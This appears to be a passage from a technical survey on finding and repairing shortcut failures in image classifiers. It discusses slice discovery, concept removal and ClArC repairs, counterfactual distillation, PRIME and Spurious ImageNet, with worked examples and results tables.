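Johnson and colleagues showed slices to 15 computer-science students with some experience in machine learning. For each slice, the students described a group of images on which they thought the model did badly. The model was a ResNet18 that detects objects in COCO photographs, and the five objects were airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Each student saw 12 slices. A slice had up to 20 images of one object, and the model had missed the object in most of them. Some slices came from Domino and some from PlaneSpot, which clusters the network's own activations together with its confidence. The rest were random errors. The students didn't know where each slice came from.

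The researchers then used CLIP to find other images that fit each description, checked them by hand, and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if the accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than on a comparison sample of images of the same object. They found at least 15 matching images for 136 of the 180 descriptions.

In the main test, 73% of the descriptions based on Domino's slices were correct, compared with 49% of those based on PlaneSpot's slices and 35% of those based on random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant.

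The percentages depend on how one measures accuracy. The main test's comparison sample was the 100 images that CLIP rated closest to a phrase such as "a photo of broccoli". These tend to be clear, typical pictures, and the model found the broccoli in 88% of them, compared with 58% of all the broccoli images. Johnson and colleagues therefore tried two alternatives that used the whole class as the comparison. The first kept the same matching images, while the second selected images that fit the description better than they fit the object's name alone.

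| Slices | Main test | Compared with the whole class | Different image selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |

The methods rank in the same order each time, so we can be fairly confident that Domino helps, but the share of correct descriptions is much less certain.

The number of images in a slice that a description fitted had almost no correlation (0.06) with whether the description was correct. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images in a Domino or PlaneSpot slice, 60% were correct, compared with 61% overall.

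A slice can be coherent and have a high error rate even when the feature its images share has no effect on the model's errors. Suppose the model misses 20% of all giraffes and also 20% of the 100 giraffes that stand next to zebras. A slice-discovery algorithm looks for similar images with many errors, so it may return 18 of the 20 missed giraffes with zebras and two that the model detected. The slice's error rate is 90%, although standing next to a zebra doesn't make a giraffe more likely to be missed. Johnson and colleagues give much the same explanation, that the algorithms select an unrepresentative, high-error sample of a group. Several students asked to see more images from outside the slice, which would include the other 80 giraffes with zebras.

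The students also disagreed with one another. Three of them described each slice, and their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices and all different for 30%. A team could treat each description as a separate hypothesis and test them all. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should show counterexamples, such as giraffes that the model found even when they were with zebras, so that users can drop a wrong description early.

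CB-SLICE's names have not had a comparable test with users, and its slices contain only errors, so each has an error rate of 100%. But its concept labels make descriptions easier to check than they are with CLIP. For the slice of supposedly medium-sized landbirds, an auditor can take all landbirds on water in new validation data, including those the network classified correctly, and compare the error rates for birds whose size the network got wrong and birds whose size it got right. If the rates are about the same, size is the wrong name for the failure.

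## Does removing the suspected concept remove the errors?

Suppose the auditor makes that comparison, and the network misclassifies 40% of the landbirds whose size it got wrong but only 10% of the others. The size errors may still not be the cause, since if those birds were far from the camera, distance could have caused both mistakes. In a bottleneck model, she can test this by correcting only the size prediction. If that also corrects the label, the wrong size prediction caused the error, because nothing else changed.

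An ordinary network has no neuron for size, so she has to change a concept vector instead, and other information may change with it. Errors can also disappear for the wrong reason. Take a network that adds up evidence from the bird and the background, and outputs "waterbird" if the sum is positive:

| Picture | Bird | Background | Score | Score without background | Score lowered by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
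| landbird on water | −2 | +3 | +1, wrong | −2, right | −0.5, right |
| waterbird on land | +2 | −3 | −1, wrong | +2, right | −2.5, wrong |
| waterbird on water | +2 | +3 | +5, right | +2, right | +3.5, right |
| landbird on land | −2 | −3 | −5, right | −2, right | −6.5, right |

The last column shows what happens if the auditor removes a direction that is active in every photograph and happens to favour "waterbird". The landbirds on water are then classified correctly, although the network relies on the background as much as before. She would notice this only if she also checked the waterbirds on land. Removing random concepts also helps, because it shows how much accuracy changes when the removed concept is unrelated to the diagnosis.

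### A gradient step towards the right answer

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, propose a way to choose which concepts to remove. It needs a finished network and an audit set, which is a collection of images with class labels but no labels for the shortcut. For each class, the method does the following:

1. Cut the images that the network assigned to the class into patches, and extract concepts from their activations by matrix factorisation, as in CRAFT.
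2. Collect the false negatives (images of the class that the network put elsewhere) and the false positives (other images that it put in the class).
3. For each of these errors, move the activations one step in the direction that reduces the loss for the correct label.
4. Recompute the amount of each concept, and record which concepts appeared or vanished.

The step is

$$a' = a - d\,\nabla_a L(a, y),$$

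where $L$ is the loss for the correct label $y$ and $d$ is the step size. Any negative activations are then set to zero. Let $I_k(a)$ be 1 if the amount of concept $k$ in the activations is above zero, and 0 otherwise. The two scores and their average are

$$E_k^{\text{FN}} = \frac{1}{|\text{FN}|} \sum_{\text{FN}} \big[I_k(a') - I_k(a)\big], \qquad E_k^{\text{FP}} = \frac{1}{|\text{FP}|} \sum_{\text{FP}} \big[I_k(a) - I_k(a')\big], \qquad S_k = \tfrac12\big(E_k^{\text{FN}} + E_k^{\text{FP}}\big).$$

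The reasoning is that a waterbird that the network missed still has a waterbird's bill, so the step can't add the bill, but it can add the missing water. A landbird that the network took for a waterbird has no such bill to remove, but it may have water behind it. Here are nine invented errors for the class "waterbird":

| Errors | Open water, before and after the step | Bill, before and after the step |
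|---|---|---|
| 2 false negatives | absent, present | present, present |
| 1 false negative | absent, present | absent, present |
| 1 false negative | present, present | present, present |
| 2 false positives | present, absent | absent, absent |
| 1 false positive | present, absent | present, absent |
| 2 false positives | present, present | absent, absent |

Open water appears in three of the four false negatives and is absent from three of the five false positives, so its score is $(0.75 + 0.60)/2 = 0.675$. The bill's score is $(0.25 + 0.20)/2 = 0.225$. Vitry and colleagues flag concepts that score above 0.55, so they would flag only the water. Each half of the score contributes at most 0.5, so a concept can't be flagged on false negatives alone. The bill would therefore not be flagged even if it was hidden in every waterbird that the network missed.

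The experiments used a step size of 20,000, which makes the correction large. In a standard ResNet, only averaging and one linear layer follow the activations used. With two classes, the gradient therefore points the same way for every false negative, and a step this long probably outweighs the image's original content. If so, the score mainly measures how often concepts that the last layer favours for this class were missing from the false negatives and present in the false positives. That is still useful information about the errors, but it comes largely from the last layer's weights.

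### Do the flagged concepts match the known shortcut?

Vitry and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds, CelebA and a ten-colour version of Colored MNIST, training ten networks on each. They compared the presence of each flagged concept with the annotated shortcut using the Matthews correlation coefficient, ignoring its sign. The coefficient is 0 for no association and 1 for perfect agreement.

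| Dataset | Flagged concepts per network | Correlation, flagged | Correlation, other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4.3 | 0.389 | 0.154 |
| CelebA | 3.2 | 0.163 | 0.124 |

On Waterbirds, the flagged concepts showed mostly vegetation and open water. A correlation of 0.389 is moderate, but no single concept has to cover every kind of water background. The threshold of 0.55 came from experiments where the shortcut was known, including those on Waterbirds. The CelebA experiment reused the Waterbirds settings, so it is a fairer test of an unknown shortcut. In that experiment, the flagged concepts were hardly closer to gender than the others.

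One reason may be that the method looks for concepts in patches of a single size. Gender is spread over the face, so no single patch shows it the way a patch can show a lake. The flagged concepts included lips, eye make-up, hairlines and dark backgrounds, each only partly associated with gender. Vitry and colleagues also mention the shortage of blond faces, about one for every 6.5 others. Some of the concepts may not be shortcuts. One flagged for "blond" shows long blond hair, and they suspect it represents the hair's shape, but the patches fit the hair's colour equally well.

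### What happened when they removed the concepts

To remove the flagged concepts, Vitry and colleagues subtract them from the activations and rescale the result to the activations' original length. In the earlier factorisation example, the activations $(2, 3, 6)$ were one part $(2, 1, 0)$ and two parts $(0, 1, 3)$. Removing the second concept leaves $(2, 1, 0)$, which has a length of 2.24 instead of 7, so the method multiplies it by 3.13, making the remaining concept about three times as strong as before.

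| Dataset and change | Overall accuracy | Worse class | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, no change | 82.1% | 69.1% | 45.9% |
| Waterbirds, flagged concepts removed | 86.4% | 77.6% | 63.8% |
| Waterbirds, random concepts removed | 84.8% | 66.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA, no change | 95.3% | 81.3% | 43.4% |
| CelebA, flagged concepts removed | 94.9% | 86.4% | 53.8% |
| CelebA, random concepts removed | 94.1% | 79.3% | 45.4% |

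Removing the flagged concepts, without any retraining, raised worst-group accuracy by 17.9 percentage points on Waterbirds and 10.4 on CelebA. On Waterbirds, removing the same number of random concepts didn't help the worst group, which is good evidence that the choice of concepts mattered. The evidence is weaker on CelebA because random removal gave very uneven results, with a reported uncertainty of 17.9 points, so the flagged concepts' 8.4-point advantage over random removal could be chance.

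The CelebA gain could also have come from removing concepts that simply made the network predict "not blond" more often, as in the last column of the invented example. The worst group is blond men, whom the network tends to classify as "not blond", and most of the concepts that Vitry and colleagues show for CelebA are ones they flagged for "not blond". A fall in overall accuracy alongside a gain in the worse class would fit this explanation. One could test it by shifting the unmodified network's decision threshold until it predicts "blond" as often as the modified network does, then comparing their accuracy on blond men.

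On Colored MNIST, the flagged concepts matched the colours, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.48, but removing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to between 15.0% and 30.4%, depending on the audit set. Random removal lowered it even more. Vitry and colleagues suggest that the network entangles colour with digit shape, so removing one also removes some of the other. A diagnosis can therefore be right even when removing the concept doesn't fix the errors.

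The scores become unreliable when the audit set contains few errors. With three false negatives, a single image can change a concept's score by up to 0.17, enough to move it across the threshold. An audit set with the same skew as the training data makes this worse, because it contains few images of waterbirds without water or landbirds with water. Vitry and colleagues suggest adding stress tests or data from a different distribution. The factorisation can extract the shortcut only if the audit images contain it.

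The method can also raise false alarms. In networks trained on digits with random colours, it still flagged one or two concepts on average. These networks were right about 96% of the time, so there were few errors to analyse. When the audit set was also unbiased, removing the flagged concepts lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to 75.5%, while removing random concepts lowered it to 81.5%. An auditor who tested the removal on labelled groups would have seen this harm, but one without group labels might have missed it.

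Methods that retrain the network do much better. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced along with Waterbirds, gives more weight to groups with high loss during training. Vitry and colleagues quote its worst-group accuracy as 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, though the Waterbirds figure comes from a larger network. Unlike Vitry and colleagues' method, Group DRO requires a known shortcut and a label for it on every training image.

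### Projecting a concept out

If the auditor already has example images of the shortcut, she can compute a vector for it and remove that direction from the activations. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) introduced a family of such repairs under the name Class Artifact Compensation, or ClArC. The projective version, P-ClArC, adds a fixed step between two layers:

$$h(a) = a - v\,\big(v \cdot (a - \bar a^-)\big),$$

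where $v$ is the concept vector with length 1, and $\bar a^-$ is the average activation of images without the concept. Every image ends up with the same amount of the concept, namely the average for images that lack it.

With $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $\bar a^- = (2, 1)$, that average amount is $1.2 + 0.8 = 2$. An image with a watermark and activations $(4, 7)$ has 8 units along $v$, so P-ClArC subtracts $6v$, leaving $(0.4, 2.2)$, which has 2 units. But a clean image with activations $(3, 3)$ has 4.2 units, perhaps because it shows a white fence, and P-ClArC changes its activations to $(1.68, 1.24)$. The method is harmless to clean images only if they hardly vary along $v$, which requires every other concept to be perpendicular to $v$.

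In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption on the ISIC 2019 skin images. Clean images varied considerably along the vector for light reflections, and those with pale skin or white patches had high values. Projecting out the vectors for reflections, plasters and skin markers reduced a ResNet18's accuracy on clean images from 83.3% to 61.0%, and an EfficientNet-B0's from 85.3% to 51.5%.

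The second network had probably stopped distinguishing skin conditions at all. Its F1 score, which combines the share of predictions that are correct and the share of cases found, fell from 82.0% to 8.5%. A network would get the same score by putting every image into one class that made up 51.5% of the data. Its F1 score would be 68% for that class and zero for the dataset's other seven, an average of 8.5%.

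A concept can also be a shortcut for one class and a valid feature of another. For example, the watermark filter also responded to pumas' whiskers. Bareeva and colleagues' version, R-ClArC, therefore applies the projection only if the network predicts an affected class, a detector finds the artefact, or both. When both conditions were required, clean accuracy returned to 83.0% and 84.4%.

However, a repair that is rarely applied will also leave clean accuracy intact. When Bareeva and colleagues added reflections to all test images, the ResNet18 classified 50.1% correctly without any repair and 50.3% when the repair required both conditions. Requiring only the predicted-class condition raised accuracy to 59.5%, with no loss on clean images. The artefact detector sometimes misses reflections, and even when it detects one, the projection may remove useful information along with it.

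### Penalising sensitivity to a concept

In Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), *From Hope to Safety*, the repair changes the later layers instead of the activations. RR-ClArC (for "right reason") fine-tunes the network with an extra term in the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\big(\nabla_a [\,m \cdot f(a)\,] \cdot v\big)^2.$$

$L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss, $f(a)$ lists the class scores, and $m$ selects the classes to correct. For a single class, the term in brackets is the sensitivity that TCAV measures. A sensitivity of 2 adds $4\lambda$ to the loss and a sensitivity of 0.5 adds $0.25\lambda$, so training pushes the sensitivity towards zero. The layers before the vector stay frozen because training them could move the concept to another direction.

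Dreyer and colleagues compared RR-ClArC with P-ClArC, another ClArC variant and an input-level method, using three architectures on four datasets. On test images that contained the shortcut, RR-ClArC had the highest accuracy in eleven of the twelve combinations and tied for the highest in the other. For a VGG16 that used a timestamp to recognise tench, a kind of fish, accuracy on images with timestamps rose from 43.5% to 62.6%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 68.7% to 68.5%. Limiting the penalty to "tench" also preserved accuracy on related classes such as "digital clock".

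The reported TCAV scores also moved closer to 0.5 in most cases. This is weak evidence of a repair, because the training directly penalised sensitivity along the same vector. Accuracy on the images with timestamps is better evidence, since it would not improve much if the vector had missed most of what the network used. Other combinations lost more accuracy on clean images. For example, an EfficientNet-B0 trained on skin images lost 5.5 points on clean images while gaining 12.7 on those with the shortcut.

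### Teaching the network with counterexamples

Changing the image itself avoids the need for a concept vector. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced a method, CFKD, in which an expert judges edited images:

1. An image generator makes a small, realistic change to a training image that flips the network's prediction.
2. A teacher, such as a doctor, decides whether the true class has changed too.
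3. The developer adds the edited image to the training data with the teacher's label, and trains the network again.

Suppose the network labels a face "not smiling", and the generator changes the prediction to "smiling" by making a watermark darker. The person still isn't smiling, so this is a false counterfactual. It shows that the watermark can change the prediction, and it provides a training image with a dark watermark and the label "not smiling", a combination that may be rare or absent in the original data. If the generator had changed the mouth into a smile, the counterfactual would be true.

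*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) describes adding both true and false counterfactuals to the training data. Delzer and Bender add only the false ones, because true counterfactuals mostly add to groups that are already large. Feedback accuracy, the share of counterfactuals that are true, indicates how much the network agrees with the teacher, and developers can compute it without knowing what the shortcut is.

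### Five repairs under severe imbalance

Delzer and Bender compared P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD with two methods that use no explanations: Group DRO and deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains only the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group. All five started from the same ResNet18 networks, whose shortcuts were known:

| Dataset | Label | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Squares (artificial) | dark or bright square | brightness of the background |
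| CelebA Smiling | smiling or not | opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | blond or not | gender |
| Camelyon17 | breast cancer metastasis or healthy tissue | colour cast from two hospitals |
| Follicles | growth stage of ovarian follicles | size |

The first four datasets each had two versions. In the symmetric version, the shortcut agreed with the label in 98% of the images of each class. In the asymmetric version, one class had this 98 to 2 split and the other was evenly divided. Each version had 800 training and 200 validation images, so a rare group contained 8 training images and 2 validation images. Follicles kept its natural imbalance, with 1,507 images in all. On symmetric Squares, the unrepaired network correctly classified 97.5% of the validation images but only 51.1% of a balanced test set.

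The next table gives the accuracy averaged over the four groups, followed by worst-group accuracy, both in per cent. All methods except CFKD received the true group labels.

| Dataset | Unrepaired | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
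| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
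| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

Over the nine rows, mean group accuracy is 64.7% without repair, 68.8% with DFR, 71.3% with Group DRO, 75.2% with P-ClArC, 78.9% with RR-ClArC and 84.1% with CFKD. The three methods based on explanations generally did better, which supports the idea that knowing the faulty concept helps repair the network.

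However, the set-up was unfavourable to DFR. Its developers recommend retraining on images that the network has not seen, but Delzer and Bender had none to spare, so for most datasets they used 32 of the original training images. The network usually classified all of these correctly already, which left little to learn from retraining on them. On Follicles, with 93 images per group, DFR came second.

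CFKD had an advantage because its teacher indirectly supplied information about the rare groups. The teacher was a second network rather than a person, and Delzer and Bender had trained it on balanced data. Bender also helped develop CFKD, so this was not an independent test of the method.

CFKD failed on asymmetric Camelyon17, where average accuracy didn't change and worst-group accuracy fell. Delzer and Bender could not find out why because they couldn't tell whether the edited tissue images were realistic or what their correct labels should be. CFKD also took the longest of the five methods, while P-ClArC took only a minute or two per run.

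These results also show that a failed repair doesn't prove the auditor suspected the wrong concept. On symmetric CelebA Blond, gender was known to be the shortcut, and P-ClArC had correct labels for it, yet average group accuracy rose by only 1.7 points.

### When nobody has labelled the groups

Developers rarely have group labels, so Delzer and Bender repeated the experiment with labels from SpRAy, which groups images by the similarity of their relevance maps. They obtained almost perfect labels on Squares but no usable labels for either version of CelebA Blond. Among the non-smiling faces in the symmetric version of CelebA Smiling, SpRAy assigned 30 images to the rare group with a dark watermark, but only 6 belonged there.

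SpRAy can separate two groups only if the maps are consistent within each group and differ between them. Background brightness meets this condition, but gender doesn't, because a network can infer it from a beard in one photograph and from make-up in another. A rare group had only ten images across training and validation, which were probably too few to show a common pattern. The watermark was in every image and varied only in opacity, which made it harder to detect than a tag that is either present or absent.

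SpRAy also often sorted CelebA Blond photographs by background colour, and in Camelyon17 it picked out images with a black bar across part of the tissue. These may have been real shortcuts that arose by chance in such small samples, but Delzer and Bender had no labels to check this. Automatic clustering was almost never good enough, so they drew the groups by hand on a plot, knowing which shortcut they were looking for. Someone who didn't know the shortcut would probably have done worse.

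The average group accuracies with these labels, in per cent, were:

| Dataset | Unrepaired | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 | 64.2 | 76.1 | 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 68.8 | 76.8 | 76.2 | 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 54.0 | 59.6 | 64.6 | 57.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 77.5 | 77.0 | 76.5 | 75.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 76.1 | 73.5 | 78.3 | 68.8 |

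On Follicles, RR-ClArC made the network worse than no repair did. On symmetric Squares, it scored 7.2 points higher than it did with the true labels, although the two sets of labels were nearly identical. Differences of this size are therefore partly noise, and small differences between methods in either table mean little.

### Choosing a repair with two images

Much of that noise came from model selection. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC require the developer to choose a layer and a type of concept vector, and RR-ClArC also needs a penalty strength. Delzer and Bender tried many combinations and kept the one with the best average group accuracy on the validation set. But a rare group with two validation images can only have an accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%.

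A repaired network that is right on 40% of a rare group has a 16% chance of getting both validation images right. If 20 such networks made their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one got both right would be $1 - 0.84^{20}$, or 97%. Real candidates resemble one another, so the true figure is lower, but testing more candidates still makes a lucky perfect score more likely. A good network that is right on 90% of the group has a 19% chance of missing at least one of the two images, so the search could select a worse network instead.

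Validation accuracy did not always identify the best settings. With P-ClArC on asymmetric CelebA Blond, projecting at the sixth layer gave the best test accuracy, but projecting at the first gave the best validation accuracy. With RR-ClArC on Follicles, using SpRAy's labels, choosing settings by validation accuracy worked no better than choosing them at random. Follicles had more validation images from its rare groups, so wrong labels probably contributed to the failure there. Group DRO and DFR were less affected because they have few settings to choose.

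If a model's accuracy on a group is 40%, estimating it from two images gives a standard error of about 35 percentage points, five times as large as with 50 images. A developer who could collect 50 images of a rare group would also have to split them between training the model and checking the repair.

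## Do diagnosed failures recur on new images and in other models?

A developer with 50 images of a rare group could also check whether the diagnosis holds outside the data that produced it. Suppose an auditor finds that a network recognises 82% of all fox photographs but only 48% of those with dry grass. Readers of her report may expect the same weakness in other photographs from the same collection, in photographs from a different source, or in a different network. Each expectation needs its own test because any of them can be right when the others are wrong.

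| Claim | Test images | Network | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failure recurs on new images | held-back photographs of foxes in dry grass | the same one | held-back photographs of foxes elsewhere |
| The failure recurs on another source | foxes in dry grass from another collection | the same one | foxes elsewhere from that other collection |
| The failure recurs in another model | any of these foxes in dry grass | one with different training | matching foxes elsewhere, run through the new network |

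Without the control group, a test on another source can seem to confirm the diagnosis when the new photographs are just harder overall. If the network recognises 45% of the foxes in dry grass there and only 50% of the other foxes, dry grass accounts for a gap of 5 points instead of 34. The control images should match the test images in everything except the concept, so if foxes in dry grass are usually far from the camera, the other foxes should be too. With 50 images in each group, a gap between 48% and 82% has a standard error of about 9 points, so the test could confirm a gap of that size but not one of 10 points.

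An object's usual surroundings can also lead a network to predict the object when it is absent. To test whether bird feeders trigger the label "hummingbird", the auditor needs photographs with a feeder and no hummingbird, and control photographs of similar gardens with neither.

To test whether a failure recurs in another model, a researcher has to decide how to describe the failure before testing. A new search of that model will probably find some weakness, but it may not be the same one.

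### Descriptions checked on held-back photographs

The fox figures come from Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2023), in *PRIME*. Domino finds a group of images and then looks for words to describe it, but PRIME starts with the words:

1. A tagging model lists what it recognises in each image, such as "grass", "black" or "walking".
2. For each class, the method discards rare tags, which leaves about 100.
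3. It tries every combination of up to four tags and measures the network's accuracy on the images that have all of them.
4. It keeps a combination if enough images share it, the accuracy is far below the class average, and every tag is necessary. With three tags, for example, removing any one of them must raise the accuracy by at least 5 percentage points.

On Living17, a collection of 88,400 photographs in 17 animal classes, the search required at least 30 images and a drop of 30 points. It found 132 failure modes in under five minutes.

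A search this large will also find groups that look difficult by luck. If the network's true accuracy on a group of 30 fox images is 82%, the chance that it gets 15 or fewer right is about 1 in 15,000. But 100 tags form 161,700 combinations of three, so if each combination picked out its own 30 images, about eleven would score that low by chance. The actual number of such groups is hard to estimate because the groups overlap and many are too small, so the description has to be tested on new images.

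Rezaei and colleagues tested whether failures recur by collecting unseen images with the same tags. On Living17, 86% of the failure modes again had a drop of at least 25 points. On CelebA, where the task was to tell young faces from old ones, 79% had a drop of at least 20 points. The correlation between the original drop and the drop on unseen images was between 0.60 and 0.85, depending on the dataset and settings. This is good evidence that most of the failures recur on new images from the same source, though they are somewhat milder there, as one would expect after selecting the worst groups. On Living17, the failure modes with three tags had an average drop of 26.8 points on unseen images, although the search had required at least 30.

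For apes, the paper also gives the accuracy for parts of a description, again on unseen images:

| Tags that the images share | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| hang, branch, black | 41.2% |
| hang, branch | 56.3% |
| hang, black | 56.3% |
| branch, black | 54.7% |
| hang | 70.1% |
| branch | 69.2% |
| black | 73.2% |

The rows with fewer tags are an imperfect control group because they include the images that have all three tags. If half of the images tagged "hang" and "branch" are also tagged "black", the 56.3% accuracy for the two tags is the average of 41.2% on that half and about 71.4% on the other half. The difference between images with and without all three tags is therefore larger than the table suggests. The comparison still doesn't establish that any of the three properties causes the errors, since black apes that hang from branches may also be poorly lit.

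The tags are often wrong. In a check of 100 butterfly photographs, 86.9% of the assigned tags were correct, and the tagger assigned 81.9% of the tags that applied. If the mistakes were independent, about 66% of the images with a given set of three tags would have all three properties. A tag may also refer to something other than the animal, so "white" may describe a fence behind a fox. Because the same tagger is used to group both the old and the new images, a failure can recur reliably even when the tags that describe it are misleading.

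Rezaei and colleagues report that Domino's descriptions carried over less well to unseen images than PRIME's. The test favours PRIME, because Domino's descriptions needed an extra step in which CLIP retrieved the images that best matched the text.

### What generated images can and can't confirm

PRIME's other test uses generated images. For each class except butterflies and dogs, on which the network made almost no errors, Rezaei and colleagues chose two failure modes and two "success modes", combinations of tags whose images the network always classified correctly. A language model turned the tags into captions, and an image generator produced 50 images for each caption. The network did worse on the images for the failure modes, as expected from the diagnosis.

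But the success modes are not a control group, because the groups can differ in several properties at once. Two of the captions for bears were "a photo of a gray bear in water" and "a photo of a black bear cub on a tree branch", which differ in the animal's age, colour and surroundings. A gap between groups like these shows that the network does worse on one kind of picture, but not which property causes the difference.

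The captions can also change the diagnosis. The language model turned "black" and "branch" into "a photo of a black ape on a tree branch", although the tag "black" may have come from a shadow. Rezaei and colleagues acknowledge this problem, so they use a language model only in this test. Rare combinations may also be hard for the generator, as well as for the network. If it draws apes on branches badly, the network may fail because the picture doesn't look like an ape.

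These pictures don't count as another source either, because Rezaei and colleagues had fine-tuned the generator on Living17 to make its output resemble the classifier's training data. SemanticLens's test with generated oxen had a related weakness, since the generator may add an unrequested animal. A stricter test would be to edit one property of a real photograph, have people check the result, and compare the network's output on the two versions.

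### From one ImageNet model to photographs from elsewhere

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) tested whether a diagnosis made on ImageNet held on real photographs from another collection and then in dozens of other networks. They call a feature harmful if it alone is enough to make a network predict a class when the object is absent.

They searched a ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial changes. The score for class $k$ is a weighted sum of the activations before the output layer, plus a constant. Let $\psi_k(x)$ list the terms of that sum for image $x$, with average $\bar\psi_k$ over the class's training images. Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions $v_l$ of length 1 along which these lists vary most. The contribution of component $l$ to the class score is

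$$\alpha_l(x) = s_l \; v_l \cdot \big(\psi_k(x) - \bar\psi_k\big),$$

where $s_l$ is the sum of the entries of $v_l$. With two neurons, suppose an image lies $(3, 1)$ above the average, and the components are $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(-0.6, 0.8)$. Their contributions are $1.4 \times 3 = 4.2$ and $0.2 \times (-1) = -0.2$. These add up to 4, exactly the amount by which the image's score exceeds the average.

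For each class, the method then takes the 128 components with the most variance and generates a picture for each, starting from plain grey and increasing the component's contribution. It keeps the ten components whose pictures the network assigns to the class with the highest confidence. A person sees each picture next to the five training images with the largest contributions, plus heatmaps, and marks the component as spurious if they all point to something other than the object. Labelling all 1,000 ImageNet classes took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained in 233 classes. One was the bird feeder, which is visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training images.

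Neuhaus and colleagues looked for photographs that contain the spurious feature but not the class's object by sorting the nine million pictures of OpenImages, a separate collection, by the component's contribution. In one experiment, they examined 625 top-ranked pictures per class that the robust network had assigned to that class. They kept the pictures that did not show the object and that three ordinary networks also assigned to the class. The number kept ranged from 77 for "hummingbird" to 179 for "freight car", whose spurious feature is graffiti. Some of the pictures kept for "hummingbird" showed bees on a feeder, and all four networks classified them as "hummingbird" even though "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

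Because the researchers kept only pictures that fooled the networks, we can't use this collection to estimate how often a feeder alone triggers the label. A small check without such selection is more informative. They gathered ten photographs each of bird feeders, canals or buildings without a gondola, and American flags without a flagpole. The robust network labelled 6 of the feeder photographs "hummingbird", 8 of the canal or building photographs "gondola", and 7 of the flag photographs "flagpole". With a thousand possible labels, it would rarely assign these to unrelated pictures, so the failure clearly recurs on images from another source for these three features. It would still be useful to test similar photographs without the feature, for instance to find out whether gardens with red flowers have the same effect as a feeder.

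### The same features in other networks

The comparison across models uses Spurious ImageNet, a dataset of 75 OpenImages photographs for each of 100 spurious features. Two people agreed that each photograph contained the feature but not the object. For every class, Neuhaus and colleagues used the AUC, as in the ox audit, to compare the class probabilities for photographs of the real object with those for photographs of the feature alone. A network that ignored the feature should have an AUC close to 1.

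The robust network averaged 0.630. The networks below differ from it in design, and the columns show the effect of their training data. ImageNet-1k is the usual version with 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-21k is much larger and has more detailed classes.

| Network | ImageNet-1k only | ImageNet-21k, then fine-tuned on 1k | ImageNet-21k only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.943 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 0.851 | 0.893 | 0.929 |
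| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.931 |

All the networks trained only on ImageNet-1k, both convolutional networks and transformers, confused some of these features with the objects. This suggests that the problem comes largely from the training images. The networks trained on ImageNet-21k probably did better because that dataset has separate classes for some of the spurious features, including flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus. One exception is a Swin-B network that scored 0.808 after training on ImageNet-21k alone and 0.877 after fine-tuning.

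The dataset includes only images that at least two of four networks, including the robust one, misclassified, so networks that resemble those four may score too low compared with others. Small differences between models mean little, but this selection alone would not explain why the same design improves with different training data.

A network can also have a high AUC and still fail completely. Suppose it gives every real quill a probability of 0.99 and every page of handwriting 0.60. The AUC is 1, but the network labels all the handwriting "quill". The fine-tuned ConvNeXt-L came close to this, with an AUC of 0.93 for quills even though it labeled 71% or 76% of the handwriting pictures "quill" (the paper gives both figures). For "puck", a network can fail on all 75 pictures of ice hockey players because the puck is tiny or invisible in many training photographs, so the network did not have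 to learn what a puck looks like.

### Tests on newer models

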